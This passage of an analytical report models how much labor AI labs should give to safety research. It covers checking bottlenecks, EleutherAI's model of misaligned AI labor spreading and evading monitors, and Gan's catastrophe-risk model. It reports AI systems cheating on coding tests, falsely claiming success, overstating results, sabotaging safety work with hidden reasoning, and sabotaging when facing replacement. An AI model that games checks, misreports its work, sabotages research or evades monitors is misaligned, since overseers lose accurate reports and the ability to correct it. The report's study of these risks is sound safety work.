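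They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. This is close to the safety loop that Carlsmith describes, in which one system helps align its successor. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the score. In the experiments on small models, those conversations had been a separate test.

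Both experiments suggest that a larger safety share would help fix faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues doubt that this will stay true as systems improve. Some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a proposed fix would take many long runs instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

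### Work that people have to judge

Most research can't be scored automatically. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six leading models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for labs that hope to use them as reviewers.

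In the October round of the same project, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. That doesn't save 65% of the work, because people still have to find and fix each error (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would probably have missed the mistake. But the need for checking can fall suddenly. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates it.

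Software development shows a similar gap between producing work and finishing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If checking were the only cause of this gap, the formula would give a checking load of about 1.8 before AI and 5 afterwards, and doubling coding activity again would add only 9% to releases. These figures are an upper limit on the effect of checking, since releases also depend on work such as deciding what to build.

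AI could relieve the bottleneck by doing more of the checking, though the evidence for this varies with what needs to be checked. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they could rerun the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

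Judging whether an idea is good seems to be harder. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who assessed AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. AI evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. So human ratings can help train better AI reviewers, at least in the natural and social sciences the study covered. Agreement with experts is a weaker guide to an idea's quality in fields where experts are often wrong.

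### Does safety research have a feedback loop?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks the feedback that corrects mistakes in other fields. A capabilities researcher trains a model, tests it, changes the training and tries again. An alignment researcher ultimately wants to know whether a powerful system will do something catastrophic when it has the chance, but can't safely find out by giving it that chance. They have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the real system.

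Physicists believed for decades that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments forced them to abandon the idea. But a lab might discover an alignment mistake only when it deploys a system it wrongly believes to be safe, and by then it could be too late to fix the mistake.

AI-generated research might make such mistakes harder to find. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can usually catch these cases today, but they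 may not be able to when the task is to assess the safety of a new system.

A lab can also reach the wrong conclusion from research that contains no errors. Suppose ten independent papers each halve the odds that a new model is scheming. If the odds start out even, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 10%, and another ten papers based on that theory would barely change it. The numbers are illustrative, but more safety labor can add little in this way even if reviewers check every paper perfectly. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

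Carlsmith replies that capabilities research has checking problems too. It also requires people to choose promising experiments and interpret ambiguous results, and AI systems cheat on the coding tasks it depends on. To the extent that bad evaluation holds back automated research, it slows the capabilities loop as well, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it, as Shah argued about the handoff. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that they hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise," suggests that AI agents also overstate their results.

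Carlsmith grants that this is only partly reassuring. If a mistake ruins a training run, the company can start again, but it may not get a second chance if the mistake is in the argument that a system is safe. A bad capabilities idea also tends to become obvious when the next model fails to improve, so capabilities researchers get some of their checking without extra work. The two fields therefore probably fall between the extreme cases in the model. Checking limits both, but safety more, so a faster takeoff still makes it harder for alignment to catch up.

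Carlsmith proposes automating the easily checked parts of alignment research first and using them to improve the checking of everything else. For example, agents could run many experiments on which review methods catch planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people could realistically check. In the model, such work is worth trying when the checking load is high. Suppose the load is 9 and a lab moves half of its safety labor to building better checking tools. If the tools halve *v*, useful safety labor rises by 54%. If the tools don't help, useful safety labor falls by only 9%, because most of the work the lab gave up would never have been checked.

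## Safety work done by systems that may be misaligned

The equations so far assume that all the labor a lab assigns to safety contributes to it, apart from honest errors that checks miss. But some of that labor might come from AI systems that cheat on their tasks, hide what they have done or sabotage the research.

The simplest way to account for misaligned AI labor is to subtract it from the labor given to safety. If a fraction *u* of AI labor is misaligned and contributes nothing to safety, *fL* in the alignment equation becomes (1 − *u*)*fL*. A lab that needed a 20% safety share when all its workers were reliable then needs 21% if *u* is 5%, and 25% if *u* is 20%. If each misaligned unit also cancels the work of an aligned one, the share needed when *u* is 20% rises to 33%. A lab could give any of these shares to safety.

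The value of *u* may change over time because AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and assess new models, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A misaligned model doing any of this work could make the next generation less safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents works on aligning the next. The plan requires that the first generation isn't scheming.

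### Cooperative and uncooperative labor

In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this feedback, written mainly by David Johnston. It divides the AI labor that builds future AI into two pools. *Uncooperative* labor is work that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag and that tends to make successor systems uncooperative too. *Cooperative* labor would pass the audit and tends to make successors cooperative. The model sorts labor by task, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labor to the uncooperative pool.

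Uncooperative labor grows through *leakage* and *propagation*. Leakage is the growth that people and cooperative systems cause by accident, for example when they train a model on tasks without noticing that the tasks reward cheating. The growth that uncooperative systems cause is called propagation.

People and cooperative AI systems build up monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data to detect and repair known kinds of misbehavior. These safeguards become less effective as more automation creates new kinds of failure that no monitor covers yet, and as uncooperative systems develop ways to evade existing monitors.

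The model measures time by the growth of AI labor instead of by months, so a doubling of labor has the same effect whether it takes three months or three years. Takeoff speed therefore doesn't affect the result, for the same reason as in the two-equation model. It would matter if new blind spots appeared at a fixed rate per month.

### One generation in numbers

Let *h* be human labor relative to AI labor, *k* the leakage rate, *p* the propagation rate of uncooperative labor relative to cooperative labor, and *z* the fraction of misbehavior that developers have both found and fixed. If people and cooperative AI systems have the same leakage rate, the new uncooperative labor before any fixes is

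$$N = k(1-u+h) + pu$$

Fixes stop a fraction *z* of it, so the uncooperative share of all new labor is

$$n = \frac{(1-z)N}{1-u+h+pu-0.7\,zN}$$

The last term in the denominator is labor lost to the fixes. EleutherAI assumes that 70% of the labor the fixes catch is lost, as when a filter discards an output. The other 30% joins the cooperative pool, as when retraining corrects a model.

The central run starts with *u* at 5%, human labor at five times AI labor, leakage at 6.2%, *p* at 1 and *z* at 28%. This makes *N* 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05, or about 0.42, of which 88% is leakage. Fixes reduce *N* to 0.30, out of total new labor of 5.92. The uncooperative share of new labor is therefore 5.1%, hardly changed from the initial 5%.

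If AI labor grows so much that human labor is negligible, and everything else stays the same, *N* is 0.062 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 0.109. Fixes leave 0.078 out of 0.98, so 8% of new labor is uncooperative. Cooperative labor leaks at the same rate, but propagation now accounts for 46% of *N* instead of 12%, because people no longer do most of the building.

The uncooperative share moves toward its share of new labor as new systems replace old ones:

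$$\frac{du}{d\tau} = 1.75\,(n-u)$$

Here τ is the natural logarithm of the growth in AI labor, so each doubling adds 0.69 to τ. Without human labor, the first doubling would raise *u* from 5% to about 8%.

### From 5% to 25%

If developers went on fixing 28% of misbehavior, the equations would stop the rise at about 16%. In the central run it continues to about 25%, because a less reliable workforce also monitors itself less well. Once human labor is negligible, the fraction of misbehavior that developers observe is roughly

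$$o = \frac{m(1-u)}{m(1-u)+1+2u}$$

where *m* is monitoring effort, set to 1 today. The 1 in the denominator stands for the blind spots that automation creates, and 2*u* for deliberate evasion. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labor produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labor produces monitoring, mainly because a hostile system has more to lose from being caught.

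With hardly any uncooperative labor, developers observe half of all misbehavior. When 25% of the labor is uncooperative, they observe a third. They have fixed about 56% of the misbehavior they observed, so *z*, the share of all misbehavior that is both observed and fixed, falls from 28% to 19%. More misaligned systems then get through and further weaken the next round of monitoring.

EleutherAI counts any run above 10% as high risk, though it says this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The central run crosses 10% when AI labor is ten times human labor. If AI labor doubles every five months, that happens about 1.4 years after *parity*, the point at which the two are equal. The run passes 20% more than five years after parity. The rise is gradual, whereas much of the risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from a single handoff.

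The run starts with AI speeding up development by about 20%, an assumption that looks out of date for at least one company. On METR's October figures, Anthropic would already be close to parity. Starting closer to parity changes when the uncooperative share rises, but not the level at which it settles.

Small changes also tip the central run from 25% into full takeover, as EleutherAI notes in *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language version of the post. In the equations, raising *p* from 1 to 1.04 is enough. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line in the long term. The model is built for a small uncooperative pool, so its results above 10% are best read as failures that happen at different speeds.

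### Getting below 10%

EleutherAI changed one input of the central run at a time to see what would keep the uncooperative share below 10%.

| Input | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labor | about half |
| Propagation | about 30% weaker |
| Monitoring | about 3 times as much |
| Rate of fixing known misbehavior | about 6 times as fast |

EleutherAI treats the first two mainly as facts about the world that may turn out better or worse than expected, and the last two as things developers can invest in. Starting with fewer uncooperative systems or reducing the leakage from human work doesn't help in the long run, because AI labor eventually far outweighs both.

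Monitoring and repair each limit how much the other can help. Even an extremely fast repair team would leave about 8% of labor uncooperative, since it can fix only problems that someone has observed. Perfect observation with today's repair rate would leave about 5% uncooperative, because known problems would wait too long for a fix.

### Monitoring effort and the safety share

The model doesn't include the share of AI labor given to safety. Its closest counterpart is monitoring effort, *m*. Tripling *m* triples the monitoring that each unit of cooperative labor produces but doesn't change the amount of evasion. To model this, EleutherAI triples monitoring productivity and cuts the evasion advantage from 2 to two-thirds, since it defines that advantage relative to monitoring. With *u* at 10%, developers then observe 69% of misbehavior instead of 43%.

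A lab that triples its safety share won't necessarily triple *m*, because some safety labor goes to other work, such as *control* methods, which limit the harm an untrusted AI system can do even if no one has caught it misbehaving. This work counts toward the safety share but has no effect in the model, which assumes that every fix depends on observation. The model also doesn't explicitly include any downside to moving labor out of capabilities research.

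Extra labor also has diminishing returns. With the returns exponent λ at 0.5, three times the labor produces only 1.7 times the monitoring, and the uncooperative share settles at about 14%. EleutherAI's advice to spend roughly three times as much on safety still holds if the money goes to both monitoring and repair, because speeding up each by 1.7 times brings the share to just under 10%.

### Where the inputs come from

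EleutherAI inferred the 5% starting share. It took an observed misbehavior rate of about 2.5% from OpenAI's reports of deception in ChatGPT traffic and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, then doubled it on the assumption that developers catch half of misbehavior. The evidence for that assumption is thin. Monitors in artificial tests catch between 30% and 90% of hidden side tasks, and organizations detect about 43% of computer break-ins themselves.

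The estimate of leakage is even less direct. The 6.2% figure is the rate that would hold the uncooperative share steady at 5% today, given the other assumptions. If misbehavior is currently falling, the same calculation gives a lower rate.

The repair rate has better support. In five Anthropic model reports, scores for known kinds of misbehavior halved about every four months. The reports also match one of the model's predictions, that newer audits find more misbehavior in an old AI system. But Anthropic also changed the AI judges that score the audits, so stricter judging may explain part of the rise. A harder test will be whether observed misbehavior starts to curve upward as propagation takes over from human leakage, which EleutherAI expects unless developers increase their efforts.

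### Does misbehavior reproduce?

The model treats all observed misbehavior as self-propagating. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston describes the current amount of self-propagation as "almost none" and says it is unclear how far it will rise. Because of this, and because leakage is also poorly understood, he puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions. If a tenth of misbehavior propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%, a bigger change than any other correction to the central run produces.

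Some of the misbehavior in the starting figure doesn't look like the kind a model would deliberately pass on to its successor. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* traces much of the sabotage in its simulated scenarios to overeagerness and role-playing. In one scenario, where a budget spreadsheet recommended replacing the model, deleting a sentence about wiping its weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Behavior that depends so heavily on one sentence is weak evidence that a model is trying to preserve its goals, though it could still enter a successor's training data.

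The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by four Claude models across 297 scenarios. The institute also gave the models work that another system had begun to sabotage, which is a rough analogue of propagation. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These rates suggest that *p* is far below 1 when sabotage passes through shared work. But in 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output hid what it was reasoning about. All the models could also tell the tests from real use when asked, so they may behave worse outside them.

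Cheating on a coding task spreads much more easily. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the tendency to copy varies widely between models.

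Vaid also found that an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. In EleutherAI's equations, misbehavior stops spreading once developers fix it, but catching a cheat evidently isn't enough to stop the spread if other agents can still read it. However, cheating passed poorly to new agents. Among those that took over with only a predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the predecessor had seen a cheat, compared with 32% if it hadn't.

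Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the experiments provide little evidence about inheritance through training, which may be the more important route. Labs train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. This result is the best argument for a *p* near 1, since successors would inherit both good and bad tendencies by default. Forethought expects developers to be able to train away behaviors that are narrow and easy to notice, but thinks that broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change. If so, the four-month halving in audit scores overstates the repair rate for the misbehavior that matters most.

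The hardest case is a system that behaves well until it gets a rare, valuable chance to do harm. Johnston argues that a small pool of such systems would struggle to hold back monitoring research, because they can't easily prevent a discovery if they can sabotage only one piece of research in 50. This is plausible for a field in which many teams can find the same result, but it is less reassuring for a lab's final assessment of whether a new model is safe, where one sabotaged piece of work might be enough to corrupt it.

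### When leakage changes

Holding leakage constant may be too optimistic. EleutherAI points out that the broader a system's goals are, the more often honesty or oversight gets in their way. Small rates of leakage can also compound. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that safe models repeatedly retrained on their own initially safe outputs could become steadily less safe, and that the effect was worse in larger models.

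EleutherAI considers an extreme case based on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which one generation of AI suddenly turns against its developer. It models this as a leakage rate of 90%. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% then requires 30 times the monitoring and 30 times the repair rate. In the scenario, the developer slows AI progress about tenfold and, by EleutherAI's estimate, puts about ten times as much labor into safety. With λ at 0.5, the added labor makes safety work 3.2 times as fast. The slowdown gives that work ten times as long for each step in capabilities, so it accounts for most of the combined factor of 32.

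Leakage and propagation can also fluctuate, for instance when uncooperative systems find a new way to spread and developers take months to block it. In EleutherAI's exploratory runs, moderate fluctuations cut the fraction of good outcomes from 35% to 25–29%, and large ones cut it to 20–27%. Good periods add little safety to offset the permanent damage that bad periods might do.

### When developers react

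The model also holds policy constant, so developers never respond to rising misbehavior by spending more on safety or slowing down. This probably makes it too pessimistic. Real developers could respond, and they would usually get some warning, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of evading monitors. A sudden jump in leakage therefore tends to produce a temporary rise in observed misbehavior before monitoring deteriorates.

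Among the sampled runs, 60% ended well if observed misbehavior at parity was no higher than today, compared with 29% if it was higher. When AI labor reached five times human labor, the figures were 79% and 22%. A lab could use observed misbehavior to decide when to raise its safety share, but not to justify cutting it, because every good run had a bad counterpart in which observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

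### Share against reliability

Adding an assumption to EleutherAI's equations allows a direct comparison between the safety share and the reliability of the workers. Suppose today's monitoring and repair come from a 6% safety share, every extra unit of safety labor supports both, and λ is 0.5. The table gives the long-run uncooperative share under these illustrative assumptions, without counting the benefit of slower capabilities research.

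| Safety share of AI labor | Half the central leakage | Central leakage | Twice the central leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | just under 10% | 25% | close to 100% |
| 18% | 4% | just under 10% | 25% |
| 33% | 3% | 6% | 15% |

At the central leakage rate, raising the share of AI labor given to safety from 6% to 18% turns a failure into a marginal success, and cutting it to 3% would lead to full takeover. But the extra labor helps by making the workforce more reliable, so spending it on safety projects that neither catch nor correct misaligned systems would leave every figure in the table's top row unchanged.

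Doubling the leakage rate roughly cancels out tripling the safety share. Raising the safety share from 5% to a third multiplies it by less than seven, while most of the leakage rates EleutherAI sampled fall between 0.6% and 22%, a more than 30-fold range. At the top of that range, even a one-third safety share leaves around 40% of AI labor uncooperative. Reliability therefore matters more than the assigned share in this model, and a lab that doesn't know its leakage rate can't tell whether 6% is plenty or a third is too little.

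## Catastrophe risk at different safety shares in a calibrated model

Unlike the models discussed so far, Gan's model gives a probability of catastrophe for each safety share. In it, a lab divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Every capability level carries some danger, rather than there being a single danger level by which alignment must catch up. The danger increases with capability and decreases with safety research, so a larger safety share lowers the risk gradually.

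The model assumes that all safety compute produces real knowledge, though with diminishing returns. It therefore leaves out the problem of checking for false results and the possibility that misaligned AIs sabotage the work.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Gan models the takeoff period, with a capability level *C* that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If *x* is the share of compute that goes to capabilities research and *K* is the lab's total compute, capabilities advance at the rate

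$$\frac{dC}{dt} = c \cdot 10^{C}\sqrt{xK}$$

The square root corresponds to a returns exponent of 0.5. More capable systems help with research, so the factor 10^*C* makes research with the same compute ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The constant *c* sets how long takeoff lasts.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

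Here *s* is safety's share of all compute, including the compute that serves customers. The speed of learning, *y*, is 1 at a 5% share. Half of that speed needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10% makes learning about a fifth faster. Giving safety all of the lab's compute, 20 times as much, makes learning 2.7 times as fast as at 5%.

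Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month:

$$\text{hazard} = \left[\text{state}(C) + \text{step}(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

State danger comes from living with a system of a given capability, and step danger comes from training a more capable one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the same two kinds of risk. If a lab takes four months instead of two to move from one system to the next, the state danger doubles and the step danger stays the same. Slowing down can therefore raise the total risk unless the extra months produce enough safety knowledge.

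Knowledge reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion, for the current system and all later ones. At a 5% share, a month of safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard and a year removes 64%. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so it reaches 75% when *H* is 1.39.

### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Origin |
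|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk under a safety regime | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment of a rival's catch-up time |
| Starting split of compute | 50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
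| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Speed-up of research from better systems | Tenfold by the end | Assumed |
| Learning rule | 0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05) | Assumed |
| Type of danger | Half state, half step | Assumed |
| Timing of danger | Three-quarters in the upper half of the capability scale | Assumed |
| Safety productivity | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% judgment |

The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and how difficult alignment is. The figures illustrate how a proposal might work, and Gan presents the results as a scenario rather than a forecast.

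The 40% figure describes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represents this as a 12-month pause in capabilities research at the start of takeoff. Safety keeps its 5% share during the pause and the lab's compute doesn't grow. Gan then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

Gan's calculation probably makes safety research look too productive, because it attributes all the benefits of the AI Futures Project's regime to one extra year of ordinary safety work. The project expected the regime to encourage safer system designs, more monitoring of AI agents and slower progress late in takeoff, when it thinks extra time is most valuable.

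Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because capabilities take about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to finish. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same scenario, puts the final hazard at 1.2 a month. If the hazard stayed that high, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70%.

Gan then assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because the final systems are still under control and can help align their successors. If the final systems instead stayed as dangerous as they were at the end of takeoff, except for any reduction from later safety research, the risk would exceed 99% with a safety share of either 5% or 14.5%.

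### Risk at each share

If the lab keeps half its compute on capabilities and takes any extra safety compute from customers, capabilities advance on the original schedule and the only change is faster safety learning. The risks for safety shares of 0% and 25% come from applying Gan's equations to those shares, and the others are Gan's own results.

| Safety, share of all compute | Safety, share of research compute | Left for customers | Learning speed | Risk of catastrophe |
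|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 94% |
| 5% | 9% | 45% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 14.8% | 23% | 35% | 1.36 | 57.7% |
| 25% | 33% | 25% | 1.62 | 46% |
| 31% | 38% | 19% | 1.74 | 41% |
| 46% | 48% | 4% | 2.01 | 31% |

Raising safety's share of all compute from 5% to 14.8% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Customers then lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or roughly two months' worth. Giving safety a third of research compute lowers the risk to about 46%. If safety takes nearly all the compute that would have served customers, the risk is still 31%.

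Many people would start from a risk far below 75%. Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The same increase in the safety share lowers that risk to 16.3%. If the risk starts at 5%, close to the lowest median in surveys of AI researchers, it falls to 3.1%.

The increase removes 38% of the cumulative hazard in all three cases. This is as much an assumption as a result, because Gan assumes that the 12-month pause removes the same fraction of the hazard whatever the starting risk. The starting risk therefore changes how many percentage points of risk a larger safety share removes, but not how effective safety research is.

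### How much the learning rule builds in

When the compute comes from customers, the safety share affects the risk only through *y*(*s*). Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% has the same effect as keeping it at 5% and making safety research 36% more productive. So the learning rule largely determines how much a larger share can reduce the risk.

Other rules are equally defensible. The table keeps everything else in the scenario the same, including the 75% risk at a 5% share. The first row is Gan's result, and the other rows are calculated with the same equations.

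| Learning that needs no dedicated compute | Returns to the rest | Learning speed at 14.8% | Risk at 14.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Square root | 1.36 | 57.7% |
| Half | Fourth root | 1.16 | 68% |
| Half | Proportional | 1.98 | 32% |
| None | Square root | 1.72 | 42% |
| Nine-tenths | Square root | 1.07 | 72% |

Nearly tripling the safety share lowers the risk by between 3 and 43 percentage points, depending on how safety learning responds to compute. Gan has no data on that response, so the 17-point fall follows from assuming the square-root rule and is not evidence for it. Dedicated compute lowers the risk only a little if labs learn most of what they need by watching deployed models, but a great deal if they learn in proportion to the experiments they run.

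The risk also depends on the fitted productivity. Gan varies the assumed effect of the 12-month pause while keeping the full-speed risk at 75%. If the pause would cut the risk to 30%, the 14.8% safety share lowers it to 51.7%. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50%, the same share lowers it to 62.9%. Extending the calculation to a pause that cuts the risk only to 60% gives about 68%.

Gan also varies the productivity of safety research while holding the danger of the systems fixed. Lower productivity then raises the risk of catastrophe even when 5% of AI labor goes to safety.

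| Safety productivity | Risk at a 5% share | Risk at a 14.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the fitted value | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Fitted value | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

A lab with a 5% share and safety research productivity 50% above the fitted value faces a lower risk than a lab with a 14.5% share and the fitted productivity. Productivity varies sixfold across the table, but giving safety every chip speeds up learning only 2.7 times. As in the two-equation model, uncertainty about how well safety research works can matter more than any feasible change in the share.

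### Safety research that AI doesn't speed up

Over an 18-month takeoff, the lab's compute grows eightfold. This growth and the help from better systems make capabilities research 28 times as fast by the end. Safety learning depends only on the share of compute, so safety research doesn't speed up if its share stays constant. Gan's baseline is therefore close to the case Carlsmith warned about.

Gan tests a more hopeful version in which the half of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. This lowers the risk from 75% to 59% at a 5% safety share, and from 58% to 35% at a 14.5% share. Even in this version, better AI systems don't make each unit of safety compute more productive, although they do for capabilities research.

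Learning takes calendar time in the baseline, so the length of takeoff affects how much the safety share can lower the risk, whereas the speed of takeoff canceled out in the two-equation model. Gan also models a 36-month takeoff with the same 75% risk at full speed. When customers give up 11.5% of their services and the lab uses the extra safety compute early, the risk falls to 25%, compared with 51% for the 18-month takeoff.

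### Spending the safety compute early

The schedule that leaves a 51% risk causes the same loss of customer services as a constant 14.8% safety share, which leaves a risk of 57.7%. A simple version of the schedule gives safety 25.8% of compute for about the first 12 months and 5% for the last six, which leaves a risk of 52.1%. Adjusting the split at twelve points lowers the risk to 51.0%. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute and is back at 5% by about month 15, just before most of the danger arrives.

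Early work does better partly because its results protect every later system. Customers also lose less when 10% of the compute goes to safety early on, because the lab has less compute then and its models are weaker. That 10% produces just as much safety learning at the start as at the end, even though it contains far fewer chips.

If learning depended on the amount of compute, much of this cost advantage would disappear. The result also assumes that everything researchers learn from early systems still applies to the final ones. The AI Futures Project thinks time is more valuable later, because smarter systems can do better safety work, and Carlsmith's "sweet spot" relies on the same idea.

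In Gan's model, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the takeoff period before it could make sense to shift safety's compute, relative to customers', toward the end. The model also assumes that better systems make capabilities research ten times as productive. If safety research got even half of that benefit, the argument for using safety's compute early could fail.

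In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan considers a 12-month pause that moves all capabilities compute to safety. In the baseline, the best time to start is immediately. If safety productivity triples during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time is after about nine months. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so even a pause at the wrong time achieves most of the benefit.

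### Taking compute from capabilities research

A lab can also take safety compute from capabilities research, which slows takeoff. Around the 14.8% share, each percentage point moved this way delays the end of takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. As in the earlier comparison with the two-equation model, a point taken from capabilities research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

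If catastrophe were the only concern, the compute should therefore come from capabilities research. Gan also counts the loss to customers, who wait longer for better models when takeoff is slower. They may also wait longer for the extra compute that becomes available once takeoff is over and the lab no longer needs to do capabilities research.

The best source of compute for extra safety work depends on the size of that second loss. If customers can use all the compute the lab frees, they get 95% of the lab's compute after takeoff, so they lose a lot from even a short delay. In that case, Gan finds that the compute for safety should come from customers. If they can't use more than the 45% they started with, some of it should come from capabilities research. The switch happens when customers can use about 63.5% of the lab's compute after takeoff.

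When customers can't use the extra compute, the best constant split is 40.7% for capabilities, 14.3% for safety and 45% for customers. The risk is 54.8% instead of 57.7%, and takeoff ends about five weeks later. If the lab also uses its safety compute early, where that compute comes from changes the risk by less than one percentage point. When customers give up only this modest amount of compute, the timing of safety work affects the risk more than the source of its compute does.

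If capabilities research already takes more than 64% of the lab's compute, losing one percentage point slows it very little, so giving up that point should be worthwhile even if customers could use all the compute the lab frees. Anthropic may be in this position. At least 73% of its compute spending didn't go to paying customers, but that share also covers free users and other internal work.

The case for taking compute from capabilities research is also stronger for larger safety programs, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last. Once customers have lost about 30% of the value of their services, taking compute from capabilities research causes a smaller loss than taking more from them, even if they could have used all the compute it frees. If their losses are capped at 69%, the best plan that leaves capabilities research alone has a 30% risk of catastrophe.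 Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers couldn't have used the freed compute.

How Gan values services affects where the compute for safety should come from, but it doesn't change how much safety a given split produces. The baseline uses a square root, so customers with four times the compute get twice the value. With a fourth root, each cut to customers' compute hurts them more, and the compute for safety should come from capabilities research in both of Gan's main cases.

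### When slowing down stops helping

Slowing capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous system arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to each system. At the fitted productivity, the extra knowledge removes more than five times as much hazard as the longer exposure adds. At a tenth of that productivity, the longer exposure adds about 60% more hazard than the extra knowledge removes.

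The two effects balance at 16.3% of the fitted productivity, where a month of safety work at a 5% share removes only about 1.4% of later hazard. Below that point, slowing down in itself increases the risk. Moving compute from capabilities to safety can still reduce the risk, because safety work gets more compute, but taking the same amount from customers instead reduces it more. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute from capabilities to safety would increase the risk.

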